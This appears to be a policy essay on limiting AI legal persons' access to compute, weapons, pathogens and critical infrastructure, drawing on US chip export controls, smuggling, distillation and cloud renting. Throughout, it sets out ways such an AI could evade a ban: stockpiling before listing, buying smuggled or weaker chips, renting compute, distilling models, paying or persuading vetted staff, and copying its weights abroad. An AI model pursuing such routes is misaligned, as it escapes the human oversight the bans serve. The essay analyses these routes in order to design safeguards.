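A lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to 5.92. Under the 2023 rule, exporters could send these chips to China if they notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days.

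Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is just below 3.2, so it was in neither tier. The rule also exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP was below 4,800. The RTX 4090 exceeded that limit, so Nvidia made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

The H20 exposed another gap, because TPP does not measure memory. The H20 can read its memory at 4 terabytes a second, faster than the standard H100's 3.35, and memory speed often limits how fast a chip generates text. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, though it soon relented.

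The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made memory bandwidth part of a general rule. BIS now considers exports to China case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule gives AMD's MI325X as an example of a qualifying chip. That chip's TPP is about 20,900, so this time the government seems to have set the limit to suit the chip.

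Chips that comply with the rules still matter to Chinese buyers. In *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Downing (2026) described buying "compliant cards" and renting abroad as China's two routes to Nvidia compute, and said both were running short.

Nvidia redesigned its chips because its Chinese customers were worth billions of dollars. The first AI legal persons would probably be too small a market to justify a redesign, but manufacturers might make chips for them if these AIs became rich. An AI could also modify a chip after buying it. In October 2026 hobbyists increased the computing performance of some Nvidia gaming cards by up to two times, according to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers*. The January 2026 rule requires an independent American laboratory to test samples of the chips before export, but a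 test at the point of sale would not detect later changes.

### Many small chips

Any limit on single chips gives buyers a reason to use more of the weaker ones. Measured by TPP alone, about 67,000 H20s equal 10,000 H100s. The H20s would be less efficient at training because the extra chips have to exchange more data, but they would still be usable.

BIS added performance density to stop manufacturers from avoiding the control by dividing a chip into smaller ones. Suppose a manufacturer divided an H100 into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, but the density would still be 19.4, so all four would be on the list. If the manufacturer divided it into ten, each would have a TPP of 1,583, which is below the minimum of 1,600, so none would be on the list whatever its density.

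The only way to close this gap completely is to count all the chips together. The newest American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, does this for data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send listed chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It describes no new limits for individual chips, so chips are still listed according to the 2023 figures.

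The total TPP of a group of chips is simply the sum of each chip's TPP, as CustomsMobile shows. TechPowerUp calculates that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

Several parts of the November rule would be useful in an asset-class ban. It counts linked data centres together if they share work as a single system. It covers chips inside larger products and chips that a data centre puts to a different use after buying them. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, but not systems that generate text, images, video or code. A ban could similarly exempt an AI legal person's harmless uses of compute, but only if someone could verify them.

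The rule would need changes, though. It requires a licence only for listed chips, so it would not cover a data centre built entirely from unlisted ones. The provision on linked data centres might also fail to cover an AI that ran separate copies of itself in ten unconnected places, so a ban would have to count the copies together.

TPP also measures speed rather than total computation, so a limit on TPP alone would make an AI's large training run take longer but would not prevent it. At 12 million TPP, a data centre can do 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second. If it ran at 40% of that speed for 90 days, it would do about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly seven times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its leading language model of 2020. In a year it would do about thirty times as much as GPT-3 needed.

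### Why the limits go out of date

Computers have overtaken export limits before. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, was too fast for unrestricted export to about fifty countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced a new measure and removed a section of rules on high-performance computers. The new limit was 0.75 trillion operations a second, weighted by type of processor. A single A100 scores at least 2.9 on that measure. The Bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* changed the rules on computer performance again.

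As hardware gets faster, a fixed limit becomes too strict because it starts to cover ordinary products, but better software makes it too lenient. If software roughly triples what a chip can do each year, a limit of 12 million TPP would have to fall to about 4 million after one year to keep an AI's effective compute constant.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the January 2026 rule, which relaxed export controls, by saying that such controls "should evolve with changes in technology" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). A ban that applied only to AI legal persons could become stricter each year without reducing the amount that people may buy. But the legislature would have to resist lobbying to raise the limit instead.

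### Weapons by design and weapons by use

Missiles, tanks and armed drones are designed as weapons and are already on the Munitions List. An asset-class ban could refer to that list, plus the firearms that federal law defines separately. AI legal persons would lose little, because hardly any peaceful business needs military weapons.

Many other things become weapons only when someone uses them as weapons:

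- **Drones.** The Commerce Control List covers civilian drones that can fly out of the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if they can also take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 km/h. A drone that flies for 25 minutes is not covered, though soldiers in Ukraine have dropped grenades from small commercial drones.
- **Laboratory equipment.** The list covers certain fermenters, vessels for growing microbes, of 20 litres or more. A laboratory could buy two 15-litre ones instead, just as a data centre could buy several weak chips.
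- **Software.** The list covers some tools for breaking into computers. A capable AI could write its own, so a ban on acquiring them would hardly matter.

A wide definition would cover all of these, but also far too much else. The federal law on weapons in government buildings defines a "dangerous weapon" as anything used for, or "readily capable of", causing death or serious injury, except a pocket knife with a blade under two and a half inches. That definition is reasonable for courthouses, but a ban that used it would stop an AI legal person from owning a delivery van or kitchen knives.

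American law on biological weapons uses a test of purpose instead. Possessing a biological agent is a crime if research, protection or another peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify its type or quantity. This test could allow an AI legal person to acquire one small fermenter for a vaccine laboratory but not a warehouse full of them. It would be harder to apply to drones, because a delivery company has a peaceful reason to own thousands.

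### Dangerous pathogens

Chip controls already combine a list of items with a class of buyers. The licence requirement applies to subsidiaries of companies based in the embargoed countries, wherever the subsidiaries operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Johnson reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) that the November rule also directs sellers to check customers for "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in those countries. But these rules do not require the government to vet every person who uses the chips.

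The American rules on dangerous pathogens do require this, which makes them the closest existing combination of what an asset-class ban would need. They cover about sixty "select agents", including anthrax, the Ebola virus and ricin, and work as follows:

1. A laboratory registers with the government, stating which agents it will hold, where it will keep them and what it will do with them.
2. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. The law bars "restricted persons", who include felons, fugitives, unlawful drug users and members of terrorist organisations.
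3. The government must approve each transfer before one laboratory sends an agent to another.
4. The laboratory keeps records, and government inspectors visit. Both the registration and the approval of individuals last for at most three years.

A restricted person who possesses a listed agent can go to prison for up to ten years, no matter how they obtained it. Small amounts of some toxins are exempt, so a researcher may, for example, hold up to a gram of ricin without registering.

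A legislature could bar AI legal persons from possessing large amounts of compute. As with guns, a ban on possession would also cover chips that the AI received as a gift or built itself. The legislature could also require data centres above a certain size to register and have their staff vetted. These rules would cover the engineers with access to the machines, who are best placed to help the AI.

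But the pathogen rules apply to only a few hundred organisations, and most people have no use for pathogens. Compute has millions of lawful users, so registration would be practical only for the largest sites. Vetting is also imperfect. In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist authorised to work with anthrax, had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before any trial, and the FBI checks on laboratory workers began after the attacks. Still, a check on someone's past can't show whether an AI will later pay or persuade that person to help it.

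The rules cover genetic material that can produce certain listed viruses, but they do not control information in the same way, and anyone can look up the genetic sequence of smallpox. The weights of an AI model are also information, and they are easier to use than a genetic sequence because a computer can run them directly.

### Critical infrastructure

American law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government groups it into 16 sectors, such as energy, water, communications, information technology, and food and agriculture. One sector, commercial facilities, includes hotels, shopping centres and stadiums.

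The investment-screening rules that CFIUS applies have a much narrower list, Appendix A to part 800 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. CFIUS uses it to decide which investments in infrastructure it can review even if the foreign investor gets no control. The two lists give different results for the assets that matter here:

| Asset | Within the 16 sectors? | In Appendix A? |
|---|---|---|
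| Large power station on the main grid | Yes | Yes |
| Water system serving 5,000 people | Yes | Usually not; the general minimum is 10,000 |
| Hotel | Yes | No |
| Data centre where an undersea cable comes ashore | Yes | Yes |
| AI data centre elsewhere | Yes | No |
| Contract to buy electricity | Unclear | No |

Appendix A is a better model for a ban because it uses sizes and technical descriptions instead of naming whole industries. It also pairs each asset with functions such as owning, operating or supplying it, so a company can be covered without owning the asset. But it was written out of concern about foreign investors, not AI, and it omits most AI data centres. A ban would have to cover these under compute or add them to the infrastructure list.

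Power contracts are harder to classify. An ordinary customer only uses electricity, and Salib and Goldstein's model suggests that cutting AI systems off from it would be dangerous. But under a contract called a tolling agreement, the buyer supplies the fuel and decides when the power station runs. An AI legal person with such a contract would control the station without owning any of it, so the ban should treat the contract as infrastructure.

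A large enough customer can also disrupt the grid by switching off. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused data centres to drop about 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once, and grid operators had to bring the voltage back down. The Congressional Research Service cites projections that data centres could use up to 12% of American electricity by 2028. According to White & Case, federal regulators had historically not claimed authority over connecting large users to the grid, though the energy secretary asked them to consider a rule. A limit on how much power an AI legal person could draw from one part of the grid would deal with this risk better than a ban on contracts.

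### Lists that are too wide or too narrow

If the ban covered all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, an AI legal person could not own a farm, a hotel or a bank. If it covered every computer chip, the AI could hardly own a car or a washing machine. A list this broad would leave the AI little to gain from peaceful trade, just as if sellers refused all AI customers.

If the list were too narrow, the AI would use the nearest substitute. It could buy H20s instead of H100s, rent chips, or buy the weights of a more capable model instead of paying to train one. In January 2025 a BIS rule added the weights of some closed models to the US control list, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed the entry.

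The better choice depends on the kind of asset. For weapons, a narrow list of things designed as weapons would be almost no burden on AI legal persons, and a catch-all clause could cover some of the rest. For infrastructure, a list with minimum sizes would leave them plenty of smaller businesses to own. Compute is the hardest because every extra gaming card can add to the same training run, whereas one small drone adds little towards an air force. A ban should therefore count all compute towards a single limit, set high enough for an AI to run and do ordinary work.

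An official can correct a list that is too wide by granting a licence, but a list that is too narrow is harder to correct because the AI may already have bought what was missing. BIS told exporters in 2023 that delaying its first chip rule by six months would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. An AI legal person that followed the legislature's debates could likewise stockpile assets before they were listed, and might then claim a property right in them. The law that creates AI legal persons should therefore state from the start that officials can add items to the list without notice, and that an AI must sell any newly listed items it already owns.

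## What chip export controls show about a ban on buying compute

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to stop Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips. These companies had money, skilled engineers and strong reasons to build better models. Their response is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether a ban on buying compute would stop AI legal persons from improving themselves or only lead them to do it by other means.

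### Who was barred, and from what

Exporters need a licence from BIS to send listed chips to China, and until 2026 BIS generally presumed that it would refuse. BIS (2023) gave the aim as limiting China's ability to modernise its military with these technologies. The rules have changed repeatedly:

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 need a licence |
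| November 2023 | So do the modified versions Nvidia had made for China, and sales to companies with Chinese headquarters anywhere in the world |
| April 2025 | So does the weaker H20, though the government relents in July |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider some stronger chips case by case |
| November 2026 | Licences become necessary for large data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies, and for most sales to five more countries |

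The effect of the chip export controls is hard to measure because nobody can observe a China that was free to buy, and no other country has a similar AI industry. Chinese developers would probably have bought fewer chips than American ones even without the controls. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The United States also restricted sales of chipmaking machines, and the effects of the two policies are hard to separate. Part of the shortage since mid-2025 was China's own choice, because its government restricted imports of the H20 chip after Washington had allowed sales, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

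### Where China's compute came from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total by adding up every route. The unit is the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's peak speed with that of one H100:

| Route | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
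| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The total is about 2.8 million. A colleague independently reached nearly the same figure by working backwards from the needs of Chinese AI models, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the total is right to within a factor of ten.

Chinese companies bought whatever chips each version of the rules still allowed. In the year before the November 2023 revision, they acquired about 237,000 of the modified chips, the A800 and H800. These supplied two and a half times as much compute as the A100s the companies had bought in the previous two years. The companies then bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. Some were presumably stockpiling in case the rules tightened again, but sales figures don't show how much was stockpiling and how much was ordinary demand, which was growing fast everywhere.

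### Smuggling

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is higher than ChinaTalk's. It is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of China's compute, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of the diversion to China. The first started from alleged diversions, adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, and had a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each sold, and had a median of 700,000. The agreement is reassuring, though both estimates draw on some of the same cases. The first also depends heavily on a guess that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the diversion, and Epoch AI considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

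Trade records also suggest that chips were smuggled to China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

Two cases account for almost 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed most of it on to China, but the indictment specifically traces only $510 million of servers to China.

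Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. No court has found that the missing chips went to China.

Megaspeed's history shows that a front company may need very little to buy controlled chips. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's owner transferred it to a new Singapore company three weeks after the 2023 rules extended chip controls to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers and almost no money. It then bought billions of dollars of chips without a licence because it was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

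Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, first acknowledged that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China when he testified to the Senate on 3 December 2026, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and argued that no company could stop smuggling alone. McGuire complains that Huang would not tell senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed.

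Sellers and inspectors had some chances to notice the smuggling. One smuggler's $120 million order was large enough to prompt a visit from Nvidia staff. But Allen, a policy researcher, told a House committee that smugglers who were warned of an inspection have copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other servers. An inspector checking an AI legal person's chips would therefore need to test what the machines could do as well as read their serial numbers.

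The timing suggests that lawful supply reduces smuggling. Allen found no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia chip smuggling before October 2023, while Chinese companies could still buy the H800, but it was under way by early 2024. When the H20 also became unavailable in 2025, smugglers reportedly brought in more than $1 billion of chips in about three months, and demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall once the restriction ended. Rising demand for AI could explain part of this. Still, an asset-class ban that let AI legal persons buy a useful amount of compute would give them less reason to pay smugglers.

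Smuggled chips can also cost one and a half to two times the normal price. Epoch AI's cases imply a normal price of about $25,000 for an H100, so 10,000 of them would cost $250 million lawfully and up to $500 million on the black market. The controls may therefore have worked partly as a tax that only a rich AI could pay. Smuggled chips may be less useful in large clusters too, because Nvidia won't repair them.

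### Chinese-made chips

After official Nvidia exports to China paused, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's main source of AI compute, at least by its chips' rated speed, according to Epoch AI.

It still produces little by American standards. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much. Cottier and Bye based their estimate on Huawei's chip sales and on how much power the buildings could use, which they estimated by counting cooling units in satellite images.

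The gap in production is larger still. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, each with about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so its total output of computing power is roughly 25 times smaller. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030, mainly because it can't get the machines needed to make denser chips. Memory also limits Huawei's production. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

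DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, reportedly plans to install 160,000 Huawei Ascend chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). Each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so together they would roughly match the Horinger site.

Training a large model on these chips is harder than running one for customers, because training needs many more chips working together. But Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is true, domestic chips are already good enough to train large models, though not necessarily the best models.

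### More efficient training

DeepSeek showed how much a developer could do with a modest number of chips. Its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model describes a final training run of under two months on 2,048 H800s, at a rental cost of about $5.6 million. V3 saves a great deal of computation by using only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text. DeepSeek's engineers also wrote software to make up for the H800's slower link to other chips.

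The $5.6 million figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments. The H800s used to train V3 were briefly legal to export and almost as fast as H100s at arithmetic, so V3 doesn't show how well skilled engineers could do without good chips.

Better methods do little to close a gap between rivals if both can use them, and DeepSeek published many of its own. Better methods matter more for an asset-class ban, because the ban would aim to limit what an AI can do, regardless of what its rivals can do.

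### Distillation

A developer can also save compute by training its model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. The stronger model's developer has already run the experiments and the training, and the weaker model learns to imitate the results.

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens of text from American models to train their own faster and more cheaply. American developers' terms forbid this, and some of their services are closed to users in China. According to the advisory, the companies therefore bought access through proxies known as "transfer stations". They also spread their requests over many providers so that no single provider would see the whole campaign.

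The list of models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released only in September 2025. Sonnet 4.5 might have helped with a later version, but not with the original R1, released in January 2025.

China's commerce ministry called the US allegations about AI distillation groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*).

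It is hard to judge from outside how much distillation contributed, because DeepSeek's own engineering also saved compute. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation as central to how these companies develop their models, and call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

A ban on buying chips would not stop an AI legal person from distilling another model, because it would be buying that model's answers. It could also pay to use a stronger model for its research, much as MiniMax reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Code to write its internal software. Model developers would have to watch for this, and the American agencies suggest looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. Distillation alone, though, would mainly help an AI approach the best existing model, not go far beyond it.

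### Two measures of the gap

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that the United States has received 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and China about 10%, including Chinese-made chips. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% of the compute, because so many of its chips are weak, according to a report on the same research (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Customs records could miss some smuggled chips, and they count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad as belonging to other countries.

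The gap between the best models is much smaller. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the American lead at three to six months and expected it to grow to nine. This is one commentator's judgment, and such estimates depend on the choice of tests and which models companies have released.

Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that world AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the sevenfold difference between the American and Chinese shares equals about 20 months of growth, so Chinese developers were much closer to American ones in models than in compute.

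Distillation and shared research probably explain part of the difference. The two measures also describe different things, since a country needs enough compute in one place to train a good model but needs compute in many places to run millions of copies. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but that America's larger stock of chips would still give the United States an economic advantage. An AI legal person under a similar ban might become nearly as capable as the best systems but be unable to run many copies of itself.

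### Whether the controls worked

Supporters of the controls point to the compute gap. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data-centre capacity of all kinds at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. China therefore has more than two fifths of America's capacity, but its share of new AI compute was about a seventh of America's. Good chips seem to be scarcer in China than buildings or electricity.

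On this view, relaxing the controls would narrow the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that exporting three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would amount to about three million H100-equivalents, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China already uses. The Council also claimed that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. This is hard to reconcile with the 25-to-1 ratio for 2026, because a hundredfold increase from that level would give Huawei four times Nvidia's 2026 output.

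Critics argue that the controls gave Huawei a protected market. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a Huawei executive's 2025 claim that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the restrictions, and Huang told the Senate that America does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. If the critics are right, Huawei should close the gap and win customers abroad. It has taken over much of the Chinese market, but it shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

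The evidence to December 2026 supports a limited version of the first argument. The controls probably reduced China's compute a good deal, but they did not keep its developers far from the frontier. A stronger test began in November 2026, when American officials and AI companies moved against smuggling, renting and distillation at the same time. If Chinese developers relied on these routes, their best models should fall further behind over the next year or two. If they keep pace, domestic chips and better methods must matter more than supporters of the controls believe.

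### From Chinese companies to AI legal persons

Once chips have been smuggled into China, they are beyond the reach of American courts. Selling them there is legal, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. But if an AI legal person were subject to the courts of the state that imposed the ban, those courts could seize its chips years after the purchase and imprison anyone who resold chips to it. The AI would also have no government to build a chip industry for it.

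But American companies can generally sell chips to each other without a licence, although export rules require sellers to consider where the chips are going. McGuire notes that the rules do not even stop sales to Chinese firms inside the United States, and that one such firm, Aivres, was a main supplier to Megaspeed. An AI legal person would buy all its chips domestically, so an asset-class ban would need checks on domestic sales, which the export controls have never had.

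A ban on buying compute would also have to be much tighter than the export controls, which can succeed by keeping China behind even if hundreds of thousands of chips get through. If an AI needed 10,000 chips to train a powerful successor, the chips smuggled to China would be enough for 66 such successors, by Epoch AI's median estimate. An AI working alone would find smuggling harder than Chinese companies did, but it would need only a small fraction as many chips.

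An AI legal person might also leave by sending its weights to a country without a ban, where a copy could lawfully buy chips or offer its services to a government in return for them. The copy would arrive with no hardware, and only 28% of the AI compute added since 2022 is outside the United States. But if the world total is about 20 million H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk reports, that share is more than five million.

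The United States could restrict chip sales to the copy, much as it does for Chinese companies abroad. Those rules depend on where a company is headquartered, as Crowell & Moring explain, but an AI has no headquarters, so the ban would have to apply to its weights and any retrained versions. The United States would also have to require licences for chip sales to any country where the copy might buy them. To control chips bound for China, BIS extended its licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, more than two years after large-scale smuggling had begun.

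## What the cloud market shows about renting instead of owning

An AI legal person barred from buying chips could try to rent them. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, get almost all their compute from cloud companies. A ban on owning chips would therefore put an AI in much the same position as them.

The simplest way to rent is by the hour. The customer chooses how many chips to use, runs a job on them over the internet, and stops paying when the job ends. Customers that need thousands of connected chips usually reserve them for months or years, because cloud companies seldom have that many idle. Tan (2026) notes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years. A customer can also buy a model's output, usually by the token,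 without controlling what the chips run. An AI could get help with its research this way, but it would have to rent chips to train a successor.

### The cost of one training run

Two deals from 2026 allow a rough price comparison. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is arranging to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. Reuters put the cost of the hardware at more than $2.5 billion, or about $69,000 per chip including its share of the servers.

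The Japanese cloud company Datasection forecast that renting out 5,000 of the newer B300 chips from July 2026 would bring in 15.9 billion yen by March 2027, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*. At an assumed 150 yen to the dollar, that is about $2,400 per chip per month, or just over $3 an hour.

| | Buying | Renting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips for one month | $69 million | $2.4 million |
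| 10,000 chips for three months | $690 million | $71 million |

These figures could be well off. Datasection planned to bring its chips into service in phases, so the true monthly rent is probably higher, and it would be twice as high if the average chip was in service for only half the period. Purchase prices also vary. Indosat, an Indonesian company, paid about $100 million for 2,300 similar chips, or $43,000 each, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. Even with the rent doubled and Indosat's lower price, a month's rent would be about a ninth of the purchase price.

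A buyer that needs only one training run would therefore need far less money to rent chips than to buy them. Renting saves less if an owner can sell the chips afterwards. An owner would have to raise $69 million to buy 1,000 chips, but if they lost 5% of their value in a month, owning them for that month would cost $3.5 million plus electricity and a building, which is not much more than the rent.

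Renting loses its advantage over longer periods. At these prices, the rent would exceed the purchase price after about 29 months, although the rent also covers power and maintenance. Tan reports that the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or $80,000 per chip. A ban on owning would therefore add the most expense for an AI that wanted chips for many years, and little for one that wanted to train a successor once.

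In a month, 1,000 B200s running at 40% of full speed could do roughly seven times the computation used to train GPT-3. Leading developers now use far more, so an AI trying to match them would need to rent much more computing power.

### What a renter gives up

A renter depends on its supplier in several ways that an owner does not:

- The supplier can cut off service. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* points out that cloud companies provide computing power only from moment to moment, so they can restrict it or shut it off at any stage.
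- The supplier can see the scale of a job, because it bills for chips and hours.
- It can keep logs of who connected, when and from where, and how much data they moved.
- It can demand proof of identity before it lets anyone in.

Suppliers do not necessarily use these powers. Tan writes that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical means.

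A supplier also can't take back a successor once the AI has copied its weights elsewhere, so the power to cut off service is useful only if somebody notices the training job while it is running.

### Chinese companies in data centres abroad

Chinese companies have used this market to get chips that American export controls stopped them from buying. Journalists have described three deals in some detail:

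| Customer | Cloud company and place | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat, Jakarta | About 2,300 Blackwell chips |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s |
| Tencent | Datasection, mainly Japan and Australia | A large part of 15,000 B200s and B300s |

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes INF Tech as a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. Indosat bought the chips after finding a customer for them. Tan thinks there are enough of them to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one.

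ByteDance's deal is much larger. Aolani, a foreign company, has leased it servers with H100s since February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. ByteDance would also rent the new Blackwell cluster from Aolani. The cluster would have the processing speed of about 82,000 H100s, roughly the same as the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, which is one of the biggest in China.

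Tencent dealt with Datasection through a third party, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Wccftech's *China Tencent Gains Access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI Chips*. A check of only the direct customer might have missed Tencent.

When these deals became public, Nvidia said the export rules were written to allow cloud companies to operate outside controlled countries. American officials have since made claims, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable, about the legal status of earlier deployments that served Chinese customers remotely.

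Renting may be China's largest source of compute, but it is also the one outsiders know least about. ChinaTalk estimated that China rents about a million H100-equivalents, by simulating the size of known and suspected clusters and adding an allowance for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would answer.

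Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use the foreign chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data so far, but that seems too pessimistic. In a training run, the chips mostly exchange data with each other, so their distance from the customer matters little if they are all in one building.

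### Attempts to regulate renting

American officials and legislators have tried for years to bring renting under the same controls as buying:

| Measure | Main effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule, January 2024 | Identity checks by American cloud companies | Not adopted |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Limits on chip exports to most countries, with duties for cloud companies | Never enforced; formally withdrawn in November 2026 |
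| Remote Access Security Act | Power to control remote access to chips | Passed by the House, not the Senate |
| Cloud Security Act, June 2026 | Voluntary reports of suspected misuse | Introduced |
| BIS rule, November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres with large Chinese customers | In force |

The 2024 proposal would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* notes that both the Trump and Biden administrations have proposed such checks. ChinaTalk was still urging the government to implement the proposal in April 2026, and there is no sign that the government has done so.

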